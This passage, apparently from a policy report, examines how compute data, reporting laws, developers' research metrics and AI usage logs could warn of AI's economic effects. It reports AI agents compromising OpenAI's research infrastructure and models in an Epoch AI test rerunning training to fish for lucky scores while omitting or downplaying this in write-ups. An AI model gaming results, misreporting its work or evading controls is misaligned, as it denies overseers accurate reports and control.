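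Huawei's sales also suggest that China has less computing capacity than the United States, although one site cannot measure the national gap. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly 0.76 times the capacity of an H100. Their combined capacity equalled about 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone had the equivalent of 1.1 million by August. The Huawei total leaves out its older chips, chips from other Chinese makers, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its own figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds.

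Huawei may become less constrained by memory, which AI chips need in large quantities. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times.

### Electricity use

Comparing electricity use would make China look closer to the United States in computing capacity than it is. Horinger, in China, has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Abilene, in Texas, has about 1,240, so the same power supports about 2.6 times as much computing at Abilene. Electricity use also understates growth in computing capacity. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, while Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

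Grid operators publish total demand within hours, but even a huge data centre is hard to detect in that total. At full load, the Abilene data centre would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. The main Texas grid peaked at about 85 gigawatts in 2023, and the weather can change demand by far more than Abilene's full load. Some of Abilene's power comes from on-site gas turbines, which further weakens the link between grid demand and computing.

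Estimates for data centres alone take longer. In December 2024, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity. Both figures include ordinary websites, email and file storage. For AI alone, a July 2026 overview in Epoch AI's collection gives only a rough figure of tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's consumption.

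### Why a building boom can be a false alarm

All these methods measure how much companies have built, which depends on what they and their investors believe. American telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did, and much of the fibre lay unused for years.

A boom in chip purchases and data-centre construction is weak evidence that a transformation is coming. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies would build on today's scale in 90 per cent of cases in which a transformation was coming and in 50 per cent of cases in which it was not. By Bayes' theorem, someone who began with a 5 per cent chance of transformation should raise it to only about 9 per cent after seeing the boom, but should have lowered it to 1 per cent if the boom had not happened. This asymmetry holds whenever optimism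 alone can easily cause a boom. Chip purchases are therefore more useful for ruling out a transformation that needs enormous amounts of compute than for predicting one.

Data on chip purchases, data centres and electricity use cannot rule out a jump in AI capabilities that comes from better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, developers could get nearly three times as much from the same chips after a year, and satellite images and customs records would not show the change.

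The total also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. For example, SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The leading developers account for a minority of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be growing faster than the rest. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

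For early warning, what chips are used for matters more than how many there are. A chip that trains a model may affect the economy months later, one that serves customers may already be doing someone's job, and one used for internal research may speed up the next model. These uses look the same from outside. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training and about $2 billion on running models for users. If those proportions reversed, AI's direct effect on work could grow quickly even if no new data centres were built.

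Governments have the same difficulty with foreign companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US cannot know how China uses compute without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would make sellers check who their buyers are.

### Rules that make companies report compute

A government can ask companies for facts that images don't show. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about their most compute-intensive training runs, how they protected the resulting models and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and capacity of large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would include training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, so officials could have learned of a training run before it began.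 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of their largest general-purpose models. A separate EU directive makes data-centre operators report their energy use.

| Rule | Who must report | When | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Companies training a model with over 10^26 operations, or holding a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | From January 2024, on a continuing basis | Smaller models; separate clusters below the limit |
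| US rule proposed in 2024, never adopted | Companies above the same limits | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months | The same, and foreign companies training abroad |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with over 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that they will | Smaller models; models kept off the EU market |
| EU energy reporting | Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | By 15 May for the previous year | Sites outside the EU; what the computing is for |

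The US cluster limit was low by today's standards. The first Abilene building can perform 8-bit operations at two and a half times the limit. A site with Horinger's capacity would exceed the limit in 8-bit operations but not in 16-bit operations, which take about twice as long. The order did not specify which type to count.

Developers can now reach the training limits quickly. If the whole Abilene site worked on one model at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it would perform 10^25 operations in about three and a half hours and 10^26 in about a day and a half. Limits meant to identify exceptional models would therefore cover many routine ones, and another notification would give little warning of economic change.

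Developers can avoid some of these limits by splitting the work. Under the US order, a developer could have spread its chips across several clusters without fast connections between them, each below the limit, though training one model across them would have been slower. The EU's limit is harder to avoid because it applies to the total compute used to train a model, including later stages. But a developer could still train several specialised models below 10^25 operations instead of one above it. Better algorithms can also bring training below a limit, even when the developer isn't trying to evade it. If the compute required halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months.

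Under the US order, a developer had to report a large training run to the government even if it rented the chips, and the cluster's owner had to report the cluster. Foreign developers renting American chips were harder to cover. The order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report such customers, but the department only got as far as proposing a rule. The EU's duty applies wherever the developer trains the model, as long as it puts the model on the European market. A company that uses a model only for internal research can generally avoid the EU duty.

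The energy rule would be hard to avoid by splitting up a large data centre, since the equipment in one Abilene building would have to be spread across more than 200 sites to keep each below 500 kilowatts. But the rule gives late warning, because operators may not report electricity used in January until May of the following year. The EU also publishes only national and EU-wide totals. The reports don't identify AI use, so a data centre full of AI chips can't be distinguished from any other with the same power.

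None of these rules counts the operations a company performs when it runs a finished model. A developer could stop training and use every chip to do its customers' accounting without crossing any training limit, even if those customers stopped hiring accountants.

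## Would AI developers' own reports give the first warning?

An AI developer can use a new model in its own research before customers have access to it. If the model speeds up that research, the next model will arrive sooner and may speed up the research further. The effect could be modest, because experiments still need compute and people still choose what to study. But if the effect is large, it will begin inside a few companies, before they sell the results to anyone whose job might change.

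Most other records would not show this stage. Suppose a developer has 3,000 researchers and AI takes over half of their work. Even if the company dismissed 1,500 of them, total US employment would fall by only about 0.001 per cent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so the company might instead hire more people while some steps still depend on them. An increase in job advertisements would then look like a sign of less automation. Data on customers' AI use leave out the developer's own staff, and records of chip purchases don't show whether the chips serve customers or run experiments.

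A developer can see the change almost at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, included figures for May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 6 September with figures for mid-August. No law required either company to publish these figures, and each chose which to include.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Their main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York amended its law to align it with California's. Developers still have different deadlines for reporting an incident, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers'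 *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Report | Content | Recipient and deadline | Maximum penalty | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | How the developer manages catastrophic risk | Public website; yearly review, changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation | Yes, with redactions |
| California: model report | Intended uses and a summary of risk assessments | Public website; by the day of release | The same | Yes, with redactions |
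| California: internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models in-house | Office of Emergency Services; every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The same | No |
| California: incidents | Date, description and whether internal use was involved | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | The same | Only anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
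| New York | Safety framework; incident reports like California's | Framework on a website; incidents to a state office in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The framework is |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation; serious incidents for the largest models | European Commission's AI Office; documents on request, incidents without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly not, apart from a summary of training data |

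New York also requires a disclosure statement from any large developer that operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

These laws are mainly about dangerous events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition would not cover a model that put a million people out of work or one that doubled the speed of AI research.

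In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. SB 53 could require OpenAI to report such an event if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Before June, OpenAI's research agents had worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that change, although the change is better evidence than the July incident of how fast AI research might be moving.

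The quarterly summary of internal use comes closest to an early warning, since a developer might discuss automated research there as a source of catastrophic risk. But the summary covers only assessments the developer has made, and the developer can propose a different schedule. Only officials with a specific need may read it. The law lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Model reports are public, but a developer must publish one only when it releases the model to others.

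### How much research is AI doing?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, but warn that many of them record automation only after it has happened. In the table below, the first two measures come from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about themselves, and the last three are from Chan and colleagues' list. The table also gives some ways a company could distort each measure without inventing data.

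| Measure | What a rise could mean | How to raise it | How to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code | AI does more of the engineering | Count throwaway scripts | Credit people with any code they edited |
| Experiments per researcher | Ideas get tested faster | Repeat runs or split them up | Count a batch of runs as one |
| Staff time saved | Researchers get more done | Survey the keenest users | Compare with last year's AI tools instead of no AI |
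| Compute's share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Charge customers' computing to research | Include share awards in researchers' pay |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given test score | Algorithms are improving faster | Train on similar questions | Leave the best unreleased methods out |

Anthropic attributes more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026 to its model Claude, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

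Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated how much the extra code might be worth. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce M times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β.

If researchers spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The extra lines may be worth less than the old ones. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for that leaves 4.4 times as much code. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers' output rises by a factor of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with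 the analysis.

AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because it also depends on compute. As a rule of thumb, Kwa takes the pace of progress to be proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. If their output grew by a factor of 2.8 and compute stayed the same, progress would be 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic said in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and in June it publicised the eightfold rise in code. Both statements could be true, so a company can sound alarming or reassuring by choosing which measure to publish.

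The number of experiments has similar problems. OpenAI's count per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its available compute had also grown a lot. Hours worked by agents are no better, because they include time spent on dead ends. OpenAI also checked whether agents succeeded at their tasks, which is more informative. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

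Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

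Compute's share of research spending is easier to calculate, since companies already track what they spend. If a developer spent $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on researchers, the share would be 75 per cent. If chip prices then fell by a third, the share would fall to 67 per cent even if AI had taken over more of the work. A large training run could raise the share without any automation. Knowing how much computing internal agents use would help, and Chan and colleagues suggest comparing that amount with the computing used to serve customers.

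The speed of algorithmic progress is the closest measure of whether automation is accelerating AI research. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If research automation shortened that to four months, the compute needed would fall to an eighth within a year, instead of about a third. However, their estimate is uncertain, so outsiders might need many months of data to detect even a large change. Some algorithmic improvements also work better at larger scale, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute.

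### Where to set the alarm

Any of these measures would need a threshold to serve as a warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't specify a level at which automation becomes excessive. Choosing a level is difficult partly because the same rise in automation can have very different effects depending on where it starts. If AI did a fraction a of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − a) times as fast. Raising AI's share from 50 to 54 per cent would increase the speed from 2 to about 2.2 times the original, while raising it from 95 to 99 per cent would increase it from 20 to 100 times. A shortage of compute would keep the real gain much smaller, but automating the last few tasks could still speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones.

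Developers have set some thresholds of their own. Anthropic's is reached when two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. Under Kwa's rule of thumb, researchers would have to produce 3.5 times as much to reach it without extra compute, so it would give a late warning. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's research-automation thresholds as not reached. A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the model came.

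### What outside tests have found

Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

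On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods instead of inventing one. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its results, which suggests that they struggled both to think of the idea and to implement it.

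Sol and Fable 5 presented their results as better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept good scores that had arisen by chance, a practice Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out these reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. A developer that counted experiments would have recorded the reruns as extra research.

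This is one task, and a different paper might have given a very different percentage. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models also fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges, with 12 hours for each attempt. Other outside evidence supports the developers' claims of rapid progress. METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person, and that length has recently doubled about every four months. For Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure.

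The developers' most impressive research results come from problems with a clear score. In one Anthropic project, the goal was for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. AI agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that agents also beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing faults such as deception.

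Epoch AI's task also had a clear score, so a clear score alone can't explain the different results. A more likely reason is that the standards of comparison differed. The 28 researchers had at most eight hours each, while Sol and Fable 5 were compared with a finished research paper. AI may already beat a day of expert work on a narrow problem without matching a whole project, and a developer that reported only its results on narrow problems would make full automation look closer than it is.

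Outside tests also come late. Epoch AI can test a model only once it has access, and newer models came out before it finished this study. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview internally before its release, so the company could have measured the model's effect on its own research while outsiders were still testing an older one.

### Investors, regulators and auditors

A developer that wants to attract investors has reason to make its research look fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a faster takeoff in AI's self-improvement could be a reason to delay a stock-market listing, according to a report quoted by R&D World. Developers may have the opposite incentive with regulators, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. OpenAI nevertheless wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress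 towards self-improving AI, which would at least give everyone the same figures.

SB 53 would correct little of this. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A misleading claim about how much code AI writes would usually fall outside the ban. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1 million every ten minutes.

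Auditors could check some measures well. They could check compute's reported share of spending against the company's accounts, and inspect a sample of code to see how the company decided what AI had written. An outside organisation could run the staff survey and publish the questions. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks could help make companies' answers comparable, and OpenAI already uses it to classify its agents' work. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but only of whether developers followed their own safety rules.

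An auditor would find it harder to establish how fast research would have gone without AI. The best method is an experiment that randomly assigns some tasks to be done without AI. But METR could not run such a trial because developers now dislike giving up AI so much. As AI becomes more useful, its effect on research speed may therefore become harder to measure.

Employees might reveal what an audit misses, but SB 53's special protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but a researcher who knows that AI has doubled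 the speed of the company's work may have no violation to report.

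## What do records of AI use reveal?

When a company starts giving AI work that its staff used to do, the model's provider has a record of it within seconds. The accounting firm in Ohio would appear in a provider's logs by January, eight months before its payroll showed any change. But a log contains only requests and replies, and turning millions of them into evidence about jobs takes several uncertain steps.

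### From a request to a statistic

Suppose an accountant at the firm asks Claude to match a client's ledger against its bank statements and list the differences. Anthropic's records include the text of the exchange, the time, the product and model used, and the number of tokens (the fragments of words in which providers measure text). Turning these records into a published figure takes four steps.

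1. Anthropic's system samples a slice of each day's conversations. If it passes over this one, the request never reaches the statistics.
2. Claude, instead of a person, reads the anonymised text and answers set questions about it, as Anthropic (2026) explained in January. One question is whether the conversation was for work, and another is how much the user left to the model.
3. The system matches the request to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation does, and then to the occupation that usually does that task. This request would probably count as work for bookkeeping clerks, although an accountant made it.
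4. Anthropic adds up the conversations and publishes only totals and shares. If a sample of a million contained 4,000 about matching accounts, the published share would be 0.4 per cent.

OpenAI also sorts messages automatically into standard work activities, and OpenAI applies privacy thresholds before publishing regional figures.

Even large samples contain few conversations about most work tasks. Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks in its January edition, and the ten most common made up 24 per cent of conversations. If the rest were spread evenly over 3,000 tasks, a sample of a million conversations would contain about 250 for each, and chance alone would typically change that number by 6 per cent.

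Companies can also connect Claude to their own software through an application programming interface (API). The firm's bookkeeping program might send Claude every invoice that arrives. Anthropic would then receive thousands of short requests to read invoices, but wouldn't see what the program did with the answers. Chat records have a similar limit. TechInformed notes that OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT requests doesn't show whether anyone used the output or whether a qualified person reviewed it.

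### Automation and assistance

The classifier also marks whether the user handed a task over or worked on it with the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five patterns and classes three of them as "augmentation", meaning that AI assists the user.

| Pattern | What the user does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a complete task | Automation |
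| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes | Automation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Assistance |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with the model | Assistance |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Assistance |

The accountant's request is directive, so it would count as automation even if the accountant then spent two hours checking the list in a spreadsheet. Assistance can also reduce hiring. If AI advice made ten accountants 20 per cent faster and there was no extra work for them, the firm would need only 8.3 of them.

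The result also depends on which model classifies the chats. Appel and colleagues classified 49 per cent of chats from August 2025 as automation, which exceeded assistance for the first time. When they reran the analysis with the model used for the previous edition, the figure was 45 per cent. That four-point difference is larger than the rise in assistance that PPC Land reports between November 2025 and February 2026, from 52 to 53 per cent. It is also far larger than the sampling error, which would be about 0.05 percentage points for a million chats. PPC Land attributes a sharp fall in automated API use over the same months to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows.

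### What the providers publish

The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index used data from a single week (Anthropic, 2026), but by the latest edition, in June, Anthropic had switched to sampling every day (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is a similar series for ChatGPT. In October OpenAI added figures for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which it describes in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026).

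| Release | Use covered | Period | Lag | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues, September 2025 | A million Claude chats; API use separately | August 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks | Automation was 49% of chats and 77% of API use |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude chats and API | November 2025 | 6 to 11 weeks | Assistance was just over half of chats |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude chats and API | 5–12 February 2026 | About 6 weeks | Assistance was 53% of chats |
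| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chats, coding tool and API | Spring 2026, including April and May | About 4 weeks after the end of May | 93% of chats produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation or a document |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Personal ChatGPT accounts | July 2024 to September 2026 | 26 days after the end of September | Monthly use by work activity and country |

Daily sampling can pick up sudden changes, including irrelevant ones. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An alarm for accounting work would go off every April unless it adjusted for the season. Anthropic doesn't yet have several years of daily data to estimate the normal seasonal pattern, because earlier editions each covered only about a week.

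The lag depends on when the company chooses to publish. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update, and its newest figures were more than five months old. Companies can also change what they report. The main text of the June edition gave no overall share for automation, the figure most relevant to jobs.

Microsoft's researchers have produced comparable scores for occupations from use of its Copilot assistant. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between these scores and Anthropic's. One company's scores therefore account for only about 30 per cent (0.55 squared) of the variation in the other's. Google has also published figures for its Gemini models. TechInformed reports that Gemini use appeared in occupations that make up more than 88 per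 cent of American employment, but that in the median occupation, use passed Google's threshold for only 21 per cent of tasks.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined usage data with estimates of what AI could do. Their measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's work for which people already use Claude. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up substantially and if it appears often enough in work-related use. Fully automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. They then average the task scores, weighting each by how much of the job the task takes up.

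Suppose trainee accountants spend 40 per cent of their time entering data, 30 per cent drafting notes and 30 per cent meeting clients. If AI automates the first and assists with the second, observed exposure is

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

If people began handing over the drafting completely, the measure would rise to 0.70, even if they used AI for no additional tasks.

Computer programmers had the highest score, 75 per cent, while about 30 per cent of workers were in occupations that scored zero. Claude covered 33 per cent of tasks across computing and mathematical occupations, while a language model could in theory speed up 94 per cent.

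Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but their method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. It could have missed a slightly smaller rise, which in the most exposed quarter of the workforce would mean roughly 400,000 more unemployed people. Kaymak used another approach and found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations.

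Hiring data were more suggestive. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The first version of the chart reversed the labels for exposed and unexposed workers, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March, according to TechInformed.

### Does AI use predict employment?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compared Anthropic's usage data with ADP payroll records for workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in this age group fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where a larger share of AI use was automation. The share of AI use that was assistance showed no clear relationship with employment.

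This is a correlation, and the timing alone prevents a stronger conclusion. The Stanford researchers measured employment from November 2022 but took their usage data from Anthropic's March 2026 edition, so most of the change in employment came before the use they compared it with. A company that stopped hiring juniors because of high interest rates might later have given the juniors' tasks to AI. Work that is easy to specify is easy to hand to AI, a contractor or an office abroad, so occupations with more automated use could have lost jobs for other reasons.

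Evidence from individual companies is mixed. The Stanford researchers cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same age pattern, but no relationship between changes at a company and whether it encouraged staff to use AI. They also cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with those that didn't.

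The contrast between automation and assistance is also less clear than it looks. If every conversation were classified as one or the other, the two shares would total 100 per cent, so a negative relationship with one would imply a positive relationship with the other. The different results therefore probably depend on conversations that the classifier puts in neither group, or on how the researchers treated occupations with little AI use.

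Edlich and Slok compared occupations with high and low observed exposure to AI from 2015 to 2025. Real wages in the high-exposure group grew about 6.7 percentage points less after 2023. The effect on employment was not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent, so the study could not rule out a large loss of jobs.

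Interviews in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) suggest a mechanism. People at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, who may not be typical. Still, the Ohio firm's payroll would show reduced hiring.

Surveys of AI users can give too optimistic a picture. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to people's Claude use and found that those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But the survey reached regular Claude users, many of them programmers and managers, so it was much less likely to include trainees who had not been hired.

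A proper test of early warning would use only the data available when the forecast is made. An economist could forecast each occupation's employment six months ahead from its AI use in a given month, then check whether these forecasts were more accurate than ones based on past employment alone. None of these studies did this. The monthly series that OpenAI now publishes could allow such a test, at least for personal accounts.

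### What the logs miss

Each AI provider has usage records only for its own customers. If a firm switched from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's usage figures would rise and OpenAI's would fall, even though the firm used no more AI than before. Anthropic's API data include only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they omit customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may not appear in any provider's logs.

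OpenAI's individual series also leaves out business accounts and Codex, an agent that writes software and does other office work. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, more than six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI. If customers made the same switch, the individual series could show less AI use at work just as automation increased.

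It is also hard to tell whose work AI is doing. Chin and Richmond (2026) found in *Work at the Frontier* that 43.5 per cent of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's. An accountant who asks for help with an advertisement would make marketing staff appear more exposed to AI.

Household surveys avoid this problem because they ask people what their job is. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used one in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* to show that chat logs tend to attribute too much use to generic activities that many occupations share. They also found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. An occupation's total use could therefore come from a small group of enthusiasts, with little effect so far on everyone else.

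The developers' own staff use AI far more intensively. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that junior positions had become a smaller share of technical hiring. Anthropic could be an early example of what its customers will do, but it is unusual because its staff know the product well and can use it at cost.

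Counting tokens exaggerates this growth. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens as in November 2025, but is unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work. At Anthropic, even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Token counts can also include a model's internal reasoning, so a new model that reasons for longer can raise the total even if its output is no more useful.

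Token counts also do not reliably indicate the value of the work. Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid work generally used more tokens, but statistical assistants' tasks used about 20 times as many as pharmacists' tasks, even though statistical assistants earn roughly a third as much.

A price cut could also increase use without any improvement in the models. This may matter less for business customers, since Appel and colleagues found that price had only a weak effect on which tasks businesses gave to Claude through the API.

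### Who could distort the figures

AI companies want investors to see rapid growth in use, but might prefer politicians to see assistance rather than job losses. They can do both without inventing data. For instance, a provider could make its product look less threatening to workers by counting feedback loops as assistance instead of automation. Anthropic found in its June edition that users stay more involved in better-paid work, and suggested that this looks more like assistance than displacement. That may be true of the conversations, but only employment data can show whether the users' companies hired fewer people.

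Outsiders can download Anthropic's aggregated data and test some of its conclusions, but they can't read the conversations to check whether the classifier labeled them correctly. An auditor could have people label a random sample of transcripts under confidentiality rules, then publish how often the classifier's labels matched theirs.

Customers can distort the logs as well. If managers reward staff for using AI, staff have a reason to send pointless requests, which cost almost nothing on a fixed subscription. A large customer can also use its contract to stop the provider from including its data in published statistics.

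### AI spending relative to payroll

Spending on AI is harder to inflate than the number of requests. An analyst could divide what a company spends on AI by what it spends on staff. Unlike one provider's logs, the company's accounts would cover all the AI services it pays for. Billing data from payment companies could provide part of this information within weeks. Edlich and Slok mention Ramp, which handles corporate spending, as a source of data on actual AI use.

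Suppose the Ohio firm spends $32 million a year on staff and $320,000 on AI, a ratio of 1 per cent. It then doubles its AI spending and hires no trainees, saving $1.2 million in pay. The ratio rises to

$640,000 ÷ $30.8 million ≈ 2.1 per cent.

If AI prices then halve and the firm's use stays the same, the ratio falls back to about 1 per cent, and the signal almost disappears even though AI is still doing the trainees' work. An analyst would have to adjust for prices, which is difficult when the models also keep improving. The ratio can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a recession that reduces payroll.

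*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, argues that employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside companies that also employ people, but can change suddenly when companies run mostly by AI outcompete the others. A survey of established companies could miss this sudden change.

Ten firms like the one in Ohio might each have a ratio of 1 per cent. If a new company with a payroll of $2 million and an AI bill of $4 million drives two of them out of business, the eight survivors still have a ratio of 1 per cent, although the industry's payroll has fallen by about a fifth. The change shows up only when the new company is included, which raises the industry's ratio to about 2.5 per cent. The measure should therefore cover whole industries and add new companies quickly.

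### The Workforce Transparency Act

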